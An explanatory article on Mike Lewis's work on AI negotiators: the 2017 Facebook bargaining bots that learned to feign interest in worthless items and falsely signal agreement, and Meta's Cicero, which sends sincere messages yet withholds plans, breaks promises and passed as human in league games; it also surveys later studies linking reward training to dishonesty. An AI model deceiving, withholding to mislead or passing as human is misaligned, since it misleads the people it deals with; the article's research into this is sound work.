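# Mike Lewis on deception and honesty in AI agents: the 2017 negotiation bots and Cicero

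## Who Mike Lewis is and what is on record

Mike Lewis is an AI researcher who has worked on two widely discussed programs that bargain with people in plain English, both developed at the research laboratory of Facebook, now Meta. In 2017 Lewis and four colleagues built chatbots that haggled over books, hats and balls, and reported that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. In 2022 Lewis helped lead the team behind Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and often break them. Lewis described Cicero at the time as "designed to never intentionally backstab".

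Lewis therefore worked on a system that learned to deceive without being taught to and, five years later, on Cicero, for which honesty was a design goal. Whether Cicero behaved as Lewis described depends on how it worked, how it played, and exactly what Lewis said. Lewis's sentence about Cicero is narrower than it first sounds, and much of what is repeated as its makers' view on lying came from other people.

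*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the negotiating bots. Lewis is the first of its five authors, a place that in this field usually goes to whoever did most of the work. The others are Denis Yarats, Yann Dauphin, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra. The *Science* paper on Cicero (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) has more than two dozen authors. Lewis, Noam Brown, Emily Dinan and Adam Lerer are its corresponding authors, the people who answer readers' questions about it. On Meta's page about the project, Lewis explains Cicero's dialogue, while Brown and Anton Bakhtin explain its strategy.

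### What Lewis said, and where

The record is thin: some remarks to reporters, a few slide headings, a video and one much-cited tweet.

Facebook announced the negotiating bots on 14 June 2017, and Lewis spoke or wrote to four news outlets about them. The most useful article is Templeton's in Inverse, *Facebook Let Its A.I. Negotiate, and the Lying Started Right Away*, because Lewis explained by email where the bots' tactics came from. Lewis said that learning from experience and planning ahead had let the models invent their own strategies. The talk of lying is Templeton's. In Fortune, Darrow's *A Bot to Schedule Your Meetings?* (2017) reported Lewis's comments on everyday bargaining and on wanting a bot to book meetings, preferably not at 7 a.m. The Verge's *Chatbots are dumb, but wait until they learn how to negotiate* has one sentence from Lewis, on borrowing planning methods from chess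 and Go. In New Scientist, Reynolds's *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain* (2017) only paraphrased Lewis, on virtual assistants, and its description of the bots' deceit is Reynolds's own.

Lewis was more direct in front of other researchers. In his undated slides for a Stanford seminar, *Deal of No Deal?* (the misprint is in the original), he lists bluffing and deceit among the things a negotiator has to handle, and notes that bargainers have an incentive to withhold information. One slide shows a bot's conversation under the hedged heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". These are headings without the talk, though, and he may have qualified them heavily when he spoke.

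There is even less from 2022. The "backstab" sentence is a seventeen-word tweet from 22 November, the day Meta announced Cicero. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey sharply critical of Cicero, gives the tweet's wording in its reference list. Meta also posted a video, without a transcript, captioned as Lewis talking about Cicero's "human-like dialogue capabilities". No 2022 interview with Lewis about Cicero has come to light. The long interviews were with his teammates Alexander Miller, for SuperDataScience's *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language*, and Brown, for *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* (2023).

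### Who said what

Little from Lewis himself is on record, and other people's words can't stand in for his. The line that best captures the 2017 finding comes from Batra, who said in the Verge article that the bots' trick was "something they discovered by themselves". Batra also spoke to CNN, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook Teaches Chatbots to Negotiate For You* (2017).

It is harder to tell who wrote Facebook's own announcement, the blog post *Deal or no deal*. It refers to "the researchers" in the third person, as a press office would. However, the news report *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) attributed a sentence from the post to Lewis and Batra, and Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* credited the post to "Mike Lewis and four colleagues". It is safest to attribute lines from the post to the company.

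Most of the explanations of Cicero's honesty come from Brown and Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked with the team. On 8 December 2022 the team answered questions on Reddit under a shared account, MetaAI_Official, and signed the answers with initials. Brown, Goff, Miller and Jonathan Gray signed the replies about lying. Lewis's initials don't appear on any of the answers in a mirrored copy of the session. The quotations about the advantages of honesty in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* are also Goff's.

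Even careful critics confuse Lewis's own statements with his team's. In a single sentence, Park and colleagues credit the *Science* paper's authors with calling Cicero "largely honest and helpful" and with saying it would "never intentionally backstab" by attacking its allies. The first phrase is from the paper, and so belongs to the whole team, but the second is from Lewis's tweet. Park and colleagues added the words about attacking allies, which make the promise sound broader than the one Lewis gave.

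| Statement | Whose words | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bots "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design" | Five authors jointly | Lewis and colleagues |
| Experience and planning let the models "invent their own strategies" | Lewis | Email to Templeton |
| "Models apparently deliberately deceptive" | Lewis | Seminar slides |
| "something they discovered by themselves" | Batra | The Verge |
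| Cicero is "largely honest and helpful" | The Cicero team jointly | *Science* paper, as Park and colleagues quote it |
| "designed to never intentionally backstab" | Lewis | Tweet |
| Cicero "might strategically withhold details of its plans" | Brown | Reddit session |
| "it does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents" | Miller | Reddit session |
| A check on Cicero's messages will "filter out the most egregious cases" | Gray | Reddit session |
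| Cicero "performs better when it doesn't lie" | Goff | Vice |

### How the programs learn

Both systems are built around a language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until those probabilities become useful, and there are two main ways to do it.

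During supervised learning, the bots and Cicero learned to imitate conversations between people, and each adjustment made the word a person had written slightly more probable. A model trained this way picks up the habits of the people it imitates, honest or not. Lewis and colleagues observed that the people in their bargaining data were generally honest, so their model assigned a low probability to deceptive sentences. By contrast, Goff told Vice that Cicero's language model had to overcome "the density of human lying" in the Diplomacy games it learned from.

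In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a number called the reward, without being given model answers to copy. Training then makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely. In the 2017 work, the reward was the value of the goods a bot ended up with, regardless of how it got them. If a misleading sentence tends to bring in more hats, training reinforces it just as it would a fair offer.

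Trial and error takes more trials than people have patience for, so researchers often use self-play, where the program practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. This worked very well for games such as Go. It works less well when the program must get along with humans, because a copy of the program doesn't reliably show how an offended person will react. Brown said in the Reddit session that methods based purely on self-play failed to anticipate human behaviour such as retaliation, and that the Cicero team therefore added human data to the self-play.

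### The game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players, who each start with one of the European powers of 1901. The aim, in Meta's summary, is to control at least half of the board. A player's units can hold a territory, move into another or support another unit, including a neighbour's, and holding more territory brings more units. Players negotiate privately in pairs before each round of moves, and Meta notes that no agreement is binding. Everyone then moves at once, which makes trust valuable, because a player who is counting on a neighbour's support has to send the army out before finding out whether the support will come, and may be leaving a border open to that same neighbour. Brown described the game, in a tweet that OODA Loop republished, as "building trust in an environment that encourages players to not trust anyone". Among strong players, according to Vice, honesty is more common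 and more useful than betrayal, because a lasting alliance allows much longer plans than one player can carry out alone. Newcomers tend to think of Diplomacy as a game of grand betrayals.

### Lying, deceiving, withholding and breaking a promise

Arguments about Cicero's honesty often go wrong because people use one word for several different acts. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made so that the listener will believe it. For example, someone selling a used bicycle lies if they know the brakes are ten years old but tell the buyer they are new.

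Suppose the seller truthfully says "someone is coming round at five". The visitor is a friend coming to dinner, but the seller hopes the buyer will imagine a rival and hurry up. If it works, the seller has deceived the buyer without saying anything false, because to deceive is to cause someone to believe something false in order to gain by it. A lie can also fail to deceive, as when the seller claims the brakes are new and the buyer looks at them and laughs.

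The bicycle's frame once cracked, and a welder repaired it. The buyer doesn't ask about this and the seller doesn't mention it. The seller is withholding, which means leaving out something the other party would want to know while saying nothing false. Anyone who bargains expects some withholding, since no seller opens by announcing the lowest price they would accept. Silence about the crack is more serious, and many people would call it dishonest. But it differs from the lie about the brakes, and a ban on false statements wouldn't prevent it.

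Finally, the seller agrees on Monday to keep the bicycle until Saturday, and means it. On Thursday the seller sells it to somebody else who offers forty pounds more. Monday's message was sincere because it matched the seller's plan at the time, but the seller didn't keep the commitment once the incentive to keep it had gone. Park and colleagues likewise divide an honest commitment into two parts. The speaker has to be honest when making it, and then has to uphold it. The difference may seem unimportant to the buyer who turns up on Saturday to find the bicycle gone, since a promise that the seller dropped on Thursday looks just like one that was false from the start.

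Diplomacy players call what happened to the buyer a "backstab" or "stab", which means attacking or abandoning a player who had been led to expect cooperation. A player who stabs another may have lied or simply changed their mind, and the word "intentionally" in Lewis's tweet leaves room for a change of mind.

Telling the two apart from the outside is difficult. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play, looks for deception by comparing what players wrote with what they then did on the board. This will find broken promises, but the moves alone do not show what a player intended when writing.

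It is also unclear what it would mean for a program to take a statement to be false. Park and colleagues avoid this question by defining deception through behaviour, as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. They look for a regular pattern and do not assume that the machine believes or wants anything. For the 2017 bots there is little evidence besides behaviour, because they kept no explicit record of beliefs or plans to compare with their sentences. Cicero did work from an explicit plan, and Goff recalled in the Reddit session that the team could watch it send a message that matched its plan and then change the plan.

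## How the 2017 negotiation bots came to deceive

### The game and the training

The bots played a two-player bargaining game. Both players saw the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and had to agree over text chat who got which. Each player had a private list of what the objects were worth to them, adding up to 10 points. Lewis and colleagues made every object worth something to at least one player and some objects worth something to both, so the two players could never both score 10. Both players scored nothing if they failed to agree or entered different versions of the deal at the end.

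The team collected examples by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play against each other. Workers earned 15 cents a conversation, plus 5 cents for a top score. The 5,808 conversations were short, with six or seven messages of about eight words each.

A neural network then learned to imitate them. Given the objects and one player's values, it predicted both sides of the conversation word by word, and then the final deal. It wrote fluent English but bargained badly. In the seminar slides, Lewis noted that this bot "agrees too easily" and had learned nothing about the task beyond how people act in it.

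The team tried to improve on this with reinforcement learning. The bot held 4,086 practice conversations with a fixed copy of the imitator. After each one, the training program compared the bot's score with its average so far. An above-average score made every word the bot had written a little more probable in future, and a below-average score made those words less probable. The adjustment was largest for words near the end and shrank by 5% for each word further back. Every word was adjusted this way, whether or not it had affected the score.

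The team also added dialogue rollouts, which change how the bot picks a message and need no further training. The bot drafts 10 possible messages. For each draft it plays out the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides itself, and then it sends the draft with the highest expected reward:

R(u) = E[ r(o) × p(o | x) ]

Here u is the draft message, x is a complete simulated conversation that includes it, o is the deal at the end, and r(o) is the number of points the deal is worth to the bot. The term p(o | x) is the model's probability for that deal given the conversation. Including it lowers the score of conversations that end unclearly, where the players might enter different deals and both score 0. E is the average over the five simulations.

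Lewis's slides give a simplified example. The partner has offered the bot one book and wants to keep the rest. If the bot replies "Great deal, thanks!", the simulated conversations end with 2 points for the bot. If it replies "No way, I need all 3 hats", the partner gives in completely in one simulation, for 9 points, and offers two hats in another, for 6. The average is 7.5, so the bot sends the demand. Whether it really needs all three hats affects the calculation only through the points.

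### How the bots did against people

Against the imitator, a bot with both improvements won 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. People were harder to beat. The table gives the average scores that Lewis and colleagues reported for conversations with humans, with a failed negotiation counted as 0.

| Bot | Bot's score | Human's score | Deals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
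| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Only the bot with both improvements outscored its human partners, and it did so because they scored so badly. It earned 4.6 points, slightly fewer than the plain imitator. The deals it made were good, averaging 8.0 points to the human's 7.1, but too many of its negotiations ended without a deal. The bot with rollouts alone was the better bargainer if judged by its own points, which is what the training rewarded.

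The team attributed the lost deals to aggressive tactics. The bots tended to repeat one demand in slightly different words, which worked on the imitator but not on people, who often preferred getting nothing to giving in. In one conversation on the slides, the human asks "Are you reading what I am saying?" and the bot keeps saying it will take the balls and hat.

The researchers told these people that they were dealing with another person, which was the plainest falsehood in the experiment. Most seemed to believe it, so the scores may not carry over to people who know they are talking to a bot, who might be more suspicious of it or quicker to walk away.

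### The bot that gave up the books

Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" in which a bot feigned interest in something worthless to it and later "compromised" by giving it up. In one example they printed, a bot with both improvements negotiates with a human over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the bot, and the other items are worth nothing to it. For the human, each book is worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

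The bot opens with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else." The human refuses, saying "the ball is not going to give me anything". The bot then writes "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the human accepts. The bot scores 10 out of 10 and the human 6.

Nothing the bot wrote is plainly false, although the exchange looks like a clever trick. Its opening message is an offer, and it did need the hats. The only false statement is the human's, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, though they may have misread their list.

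If the bot deceived its partner, it did so by implication. Asking for the books suggested that they were worth something to it, so giving them up looked like a sacrifice. This could have gained the bot points. A human who knew that the books and the ball were worthless to the bot could have held out for one hat each, leaving the human with 8 points and the bot with 5.

The bot's opening request may reflect indifference rather than deception, though, because the bot scores 10 with or without the books. Its "concession" may have followed only because the human said no. Asking for the hats straight away might well have won the same deal, since that deal left the human with 6 points, the average score when people played each other.

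A second example, under the heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive" in the slides, is slightly stronger evidence of deception. One object, evidently the ball, is worth all 10 points to the bot. The bot says it would like the ball and two hats, the human asks for the book and three hats, and the bot agrees to take the ball and one hat. "I would like" comes closer to a false claim about what the hats are worth, but it is also the ordinary way to make an offer in this game, and the bot still ends up with a hat that is worth nothing to it.

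Lewis and colleagues did not report how often the bots used the tactic, and did not compare them with the imitator or with the people it had copied. The examples make it plausible that the bots learned to deceive, but they are not enough to show that training for points made deception more common.

Another of the bots' habits was arguably more misleading than their behavior with the books. They often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. The team explained that in the human conversations, such phrases usually come near the end and partners rarely keep haggling after them, so the bot's simulations predict that an offer starting this way will be accepted. The team classed this as a coherence problem, but it is also a false signal of agreement, which the bot sends because doing so raises its predicted score.

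### Where the tactic came from

The phrase "without any explicit human design" is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody wrote a rule telling the bots to feign interest. Accounts differ on where the tactic came from. Lewis and colleagues attributed it to the pursuit of points. In their account, a model that imitates mostly honest people is unlikely to produce a deceptive sentence, but such a sentence can still earn a high reward. Facebook's announcement also said the bot had discovered the tactic, but added that "people use" it "regularly". According to a Quartz report reproduced in Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie*, Facebook wasn't sure whether the bot had learned the tactic from human negotiators or found it by accident. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper on giving chatbots ethical values, says the bots learned deception from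 human negotiators, although the passage it quotes from Lewis and colleagues attributes the deception to the bots' goals.

The deception could have come from both the human conversations and the reward. Rollouts can only choose among 10 drafts, which come from a model trained on human conversations, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen sentences that the bot already sometimes produces. Mechanical Turk workers routinely wrote sentences like "You can have the ball if I can have everything else", which is misleading only when "everything else" includes things the speaker has no use for. So the wording very probably came from people, and the reward helped to decide when the bot used it. How much the reward added is an open question, because some of those workers surely asked for objects they didn't need. Counting how often they and each bot did so would do much to answer this, and it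 is feasible because Lewis and colleagues published the conversations and the code.

Nothing in the reward or the rest of the setup discouraged deception. The players never saw each other's values, even afterwards, so nobody could catch a bluff. Each conversation was a single encounter between strangers, so a bot never had to face anyone it had misled again. The practice partner was a fixed model that imitated mostly honest people, so it could not learn to guard against deception however often the bot misled it. The simulated partner in the rollouts had much the same weakness.

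People had chosen all of these conditions. Lewis came close to saying so later that summer, when answering questions from the fact-checking site Snopes. Lewis said that AI systems often solve problems in ways that are hard to interpret, but are "always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people".

### What Lewis treated as a fault

Lewis commented most fully on the bots' tactics in the email to Templeton, writing that "the models weren't trained to use any specific negotiating strategy." This fairly describes the method but leaves open whether the strategies the bots invented instead were welcome.

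Otherwise Lewis talked to reporters mostly about usefulness. In the email to Templeton, Lewis mentioned customer support and scheduling. Lewis told Darrow that a scheduling bot "would respect my preferences and get me an outcome". In Reynolds's paraphrase, Lewis described assistants that could help with something as complex as buying or selling a property. Lewis's comment to The Verge was about planning techniques.

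None of these remarks describes deception as something to fix. They describe bargaining from the bot owner's side and barely mention the colleague or estate agent on the other side. It would be unfair to infer approval from this, because reporters choose what to print and none of the articles records Lewis being asked whether the bots should be honest.

The slides and the paper are better evidence, because the researchers chose what to criticise in them. Lewis headed one slide "Models learn some poor tactics" and noted on another that the bots negotiate "(too) aggressively". His slide on deception contains no such criticism. In the paper, the team called for future work on the repetitive demands but not on the deceit.

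The team did fix one unwanted side effect, which became more famous than the deception. In some early experiments, both bots kept learning from each other and were rewarded for points but not for good English. They drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". By late July, news outlets were reporting that alarmed researchers had shut down bots with a secret language. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. The researchers had stopped those experiments and changed the training, which Lewis pointed out is routine. They kept one of the two bots fixed and added a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. According to The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, Lewis told Fast Company that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

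The gibberish and the deception came from the same weakness in training, which is easier to see in the gibberish. The reward counted only points, so the bots could lose other qualities the researchers wanted. The researchers added rounds of imitation to keep the English readable. They added nothing specifically for honesty, although the imitation probably pulled the bots back towards honest habits too.

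### Later experiments on reward and honesty

Researchers have since measured honesty before and after training, which the 2017 study did not do. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) is the closest parallel. In it, two language models haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. The buyer has a maximum price, the seller a minimum, and the gap between them is the profit the two can share. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with openly available weights, and rewarded it only for its own share of the profit. As in 2017, the partner stayed fixed and no bargain affected the next. Another model, GPT-5.2, knew both price limits and scored honesty from 0, for an outright lie about one's limit, to 4, for helping the other side against one's own interest. Keeping quiet without misleading anyone scored 2.

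A trained buyer that knew the seller's limit moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the available profit, and its honesty mark fell by about 0.35. Trained sellers gained 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and their marks fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the harsher method, the buyer paid more than their maximum in the average deal. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points, similar to the trouble the 2017 bots had reaching deals with people.

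However, part of the fall in honesty scores may reflect tougher bargaining rather than more deception. In one example, from a version of the experiment in which both sides trained together, the judge gave a seller 0 for honesty because it said it was looking for a fair price that benefits both parties while asking $7.00 for salt that the buyer valued at $6.17. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observed that the language stayed bland after this training while the offers became more extreme. The conversation about the books is ambiguous in the same way.

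*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for an audience instead of haggling. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between pairs of them. The models then trained on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's comments too. A separate model checked what they wrote against the original product description, biography or news article. Harmful content, including false claims and populist rhetoric, increased in nine out of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

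Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou highlight is from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The largest relative rise was in social media posts by the Qwen model, where disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79%, but in posts by the other model, Llama, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading but sold hardly any better, so the false claims can't have helped its sales much. These results support a modest version of the 2017 claim: training for success often makes a model less honest, but how much depends a good deal on the model and the task.

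In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on Lewis's game. They measured deception by how far a listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, which captures misleading offers as well as false statements. Telling the models to maximise their points made them markedly less misleading in this game. Although this was an instruction rather than training, the result suggests that pursuing points need not lead to deceit, even in the game where Lewis and colleagues found it.

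The same team then added honesty to the reward in a different task, where a seller describes a house to a possible buyer. A small Llama model trained to avoid misleading the buyer scored 0.11 on a scale of deception from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. It also scored lower on the task itself, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Scores varied widely between conversations, and Abdulhai and colleagues did not consider the drop a significant sacrifice, but a company that trains a bot to sell houses might.

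## How Cicero was built to say what it planned

Unlike the 2017 bots, Cicero plans and writes in separate steps. A planner picks the moves, and a language model then writes messages about them. This let the team check each message against the planned moves.

### From the plan to the message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, call the plan behind a message its "intent". The intent lists the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it wants the recipient to make.

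To find those moves, Cicero first predicts what everyone will do. A model trained on human games uses the board and Cicero's conversations to give each possible set of orders a probability. On its own, this model is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model plays England and gives a probability of about 94% to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England never agreed to this, but the model now gives Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement.

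Cicero corrects the predictions with a planning method called piKL. It assumes that players want to score well but tend to play as people usually do, so each player tries to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, a probability for each available set of orders, and u(π) is the score it should earn against the other players' predicted policies. The imitation model's prediction is τ, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from it. The number λ sets the penalty for departing, so a player with a lower λ is freer to depart from human habit to score points. Each opponent's λ is unknown, so Cicero draws it from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, and refines its predictions over 256 rounds for each opponent.

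For its own move, Cicero picks the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ × ln τ(a)

with λ fixed at 0.003. Because τ takes the conversation into account, it will usually give a higher probability to keeping a promise than to breaking it. The second term therefore favours consistency, but only slightly. Final scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.143 across the seven players. If the conversation makes keeping a promise a hundred times as probable as breaking it, the term is worth 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, and Cicero will break the promise for any larger gain. The planning that protects Cicero from Russia's false thanks also leaves it free to drop its own promises.

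The intent contains Cicero's chosen move and a move for the recipient. To choose the recipient's move, Cicero shortlists moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly suggest, then picks the one that is best for Cicero. The intent extends to the next turn in which units move, about half a game year ahead. To save time, an imitation model fills in that later part without any planning. Cicero therefore fully plans only the moves for the current turn, and a promise about next year may have no plan behind it.

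The language model then drafts messages to fit the intent. If the plan has England supporting France into Burgundy, for instance, the model might draft a request to England for that support. Several filters discard bad drafts. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in the league games they rejected 53% of the model's drafts. The main check against messages that contradict the plan is another filter, which estimates how likely Cicero's planned move looks from the conversation, with and without the new message. It discards the message if adding it makes the move look noticeably less likely.

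Another filter helps keep Cicero's plans secret. It compares eight drafts by how well Cicero's planned move would do after the recipient read each one, and drops the worst three if the differences are large enough. A message that warns a neighbour of an attack will rank low, because the neighbour would defend. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where it would be foolish to announce "rock". Like the 2017 dialogue rollouts, the filter scores drafts by expected points, but the rollouts sent the best draft, while Cicero chooses at random from those left. When Cicero plans an attack, the two filters together tend to remove drafts that suggest a different move and drafts that reveal the attack, so the victim should mostly receive messages that reveal little.

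Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan when the turn ends. In one example, Cicero plays France and has just offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and pulls back its fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh instead.

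Because the league's turns lasted five minutes and Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, the team ran each conversation on its own machine. Only a new message from the same player could interrupt that machine, so Cicero could send England a message after something Germany wrote had already changed Cicero's plan. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages could be "slightly stale" in this way.

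### Lies in the training data

Training the language model required examples of messages paired with plans. The team had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy.net, but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote each message. The moves players later made were a poor substitute, because some players were lying and others changed their minds later in the turn.

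The team therefore trained another model to infer which moves a conversation was about. To give it mostly honest examples, they scored each turn for lying by estimating how likely someone was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The trained model then labelled every message in the data. Its input was the conversation up to that message, followed by an invented exchange in which both players said they had entered the moves they had discussed. It therefore predicted the moves that would follow if the conversation had ended there in agreement.

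When a human promised support and then attacked, the promise should therefore be labeled with the support. The language model still learned from the lie, but as an example of what someone who really planned to help would write. It learned only by imitation. Reinforcement learning trained Cicero's planner, through self-play without messages, so no reward made the language model more likely to write a misleading sentence, as rewards could have done with the 2017 negotiation bots.

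On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the inferred moves included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Removing the suspect turns raised the figure from 93% to 97%.

Two expert players on the team judged Cicero's unfiltered drafts in 126 situations and found that 93% were consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for drafts written without intents. In another test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them and also discarded 24% of the other messages. Only 20 of the 1,013 messages in that test were contradictions, about 2%, compared with 7% in the first test. Depending on which rate is more typical, roughly 1% to 3% of the messages that passed this filter would still have contradicted the plan, or between one and four of the about 130 messages Cicero sent per game.

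Meta AI (2022) gave an example of Cicero's inconsistency in its announcement. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" The contradiction looks more like confusion than deliberate deception.

A message can also match the plan and still be false, because the intent covers only moves by Cicero and the recipient, not Cicero's reasons or what a third player is doing. The team considered richer intents, including third-party moves, but they were harder to label and to choose during play. The language model also tended to invent a personal life and earlier games, because people in the training data often chatted about these things. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", to reduce this.

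### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero scored "more than double" its opponents' average. This is correct but slightly flattering, because the scores in each game add up to 100%, so whatever Cicero gains lowers the average of the other six. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%. The result is still strong, though the format kept conversations short. Emily Dinan, of the Cicero team, said in the MetaAI_Official answers that longer turns would give people more time to question the bot's mistakes.

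The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the team did not tell players that they were facing an AI in these games until the research was over. The team withheld this because some players in an earlier experiment without messages had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. Even so, Cicero's opponents wrongly believed they were playing against a human, a more basic mistake than misjudging where an army would move, and the team's honesty measures did not address it.

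### What Lewis said about Cicero

Lewis presented this as an achievement. In the fourth tweet of a five-tweet thread, he wrote that filtering out erroneous messages had let the agent "pass for human in 40 games", and he invited readers to guess which player in a screenshot was the AI. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reproduced the tweet.

In another tweet, Lewis wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", but that "sometimes it changes its mind". Alexander Miller and Andrew Goff gave much the same account in the Reddit session, where Goff wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident.

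Lewis's statement describes the design fairly, because the labels, the intents and the filter for contradictions all push messages towards the current plan. But "all its messages" overstates the results, because some drafts contradicted the plan, the filter missed about a third of the contradictions in its test, and other messages were already out of date when Cicero sent them. The statement also has more important limits, which would remain even if every message had matched the plan.

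### A sincere promise that Cicero breaks

Suppose Cicero is France, with an army in Burgundy and a fleet in the English Channel. England wants Belgium and asks for help. Cicero's best plan at that moment is to support England with the army, so it promises that support. England relies on the promise and sends a fleet towards Belgium, leaving London empty.

Before the turn ends, Germany tells Cicero that it is about to attack England. Cicero recalculates. Suppose the expected score is now 0.20 if Cicero keeps its promise and 0.23 if it takes London. Having read the promise, the imitation model gives the support a probability of 0.6 and the attack only 0.01. These numbers are invented, but Cicero's rule then gives

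Support: 0.20 + 0.003 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.198

Attack: 0.23 + 0.003 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.216

The fleet takes London, and the support for Belgium never comes.

Nothing in the design makes Cicero warn England. The model that decides whether to send another message takes the board and the conversation as input but not the plan, so a change of plan doesn't by itself prompt a message. The team added a rule that prompts Cicero to write to a player when its initial plan for the turn involves cooperating with them, but they describe no such rule for withdrawing an offer. If the language model drafted a warning anyway, the filter that protects secrets would probably drop it.

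Cicero has not lied here, because its promise was sincere and it only withheld information later. But England now believes something false, Cicero gains from that belief, and the attack is a backstab in the usual Diplomacy sense.

Whether the backstab was intentional depends on the moment. Cicero had no plan to attack when it made the promise, but it later chose the attack as deliberately as any other move, with the promise among its inputs. Lewis's claim therefore holds only if "intentionally backstab" means making a promise while already planning to break it. The rest of the tweet suggests that Lewis meant this, and the remark about Cicero changing its mind allows for a later decision to attack. But people often repeat only the first few words. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a critical essay, says the tweet implied that Cicero could not deliberately deceive, which goes further than what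 Lewis wrote. Lewis promised sincere messages, but did not mention full disclosure or keeping commitments.

An opponent who knows about this kind of sincerity can still get some use from it. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Cicero will not mislead on purpose but will go back on its word, and that a player who knew this could exploit it by checking in every turn. England could have asked again just before the deadline, treating a clear "yes" as good evidence and a vague answer as a reason to guard London.

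### Why the team chose honesty

Lewis gave no reason for the design in his tweet. The reasons his teammates gave are mostly about winning. Miller said the best players very rarely lie because lying destroys trust. Goff told Vice that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, even when it openly told players it was attacking them. Goff thought such openness makes a player's other promises easier to believe.

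Goff also said that Cicero "learned on its own" not to volunteer information, but would usually answer a direct question honestly. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the supplement, since the team built a filter to stop such leaks. 62% of the time, expert players preferred messages that passed the filter to those it rejected. Noam Brown said more directly in the Reddit session that Cicero might strategically withhold its plans from a player it had chosen to attack. If openness about attacks was as harmless as Goff suggested, the team had little reason to build the filter. Goff gave no figures, and may have been describing earlier versions.

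Adam Lerer wrote that the team had abandoned deception partly because Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". Cicero's design makes this plausible. It considered how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The model that estimated its future score used the board and recent moves but no messages, so it could account for an attack but not for the broken promise that came before it. Cicero would therefore have greatly underestimated how much a lie would hurt its own prospects, and would probably have lied far too often. Requiring messages to match the plan removes the need to estimate that harm for each lie.

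Lerer's word "abandoned" suggests that the team tried deception first. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* similarly reported that early versions were "outright deceptive" and that researchers added filters to make Cicero lie less, but its account is second-hand.

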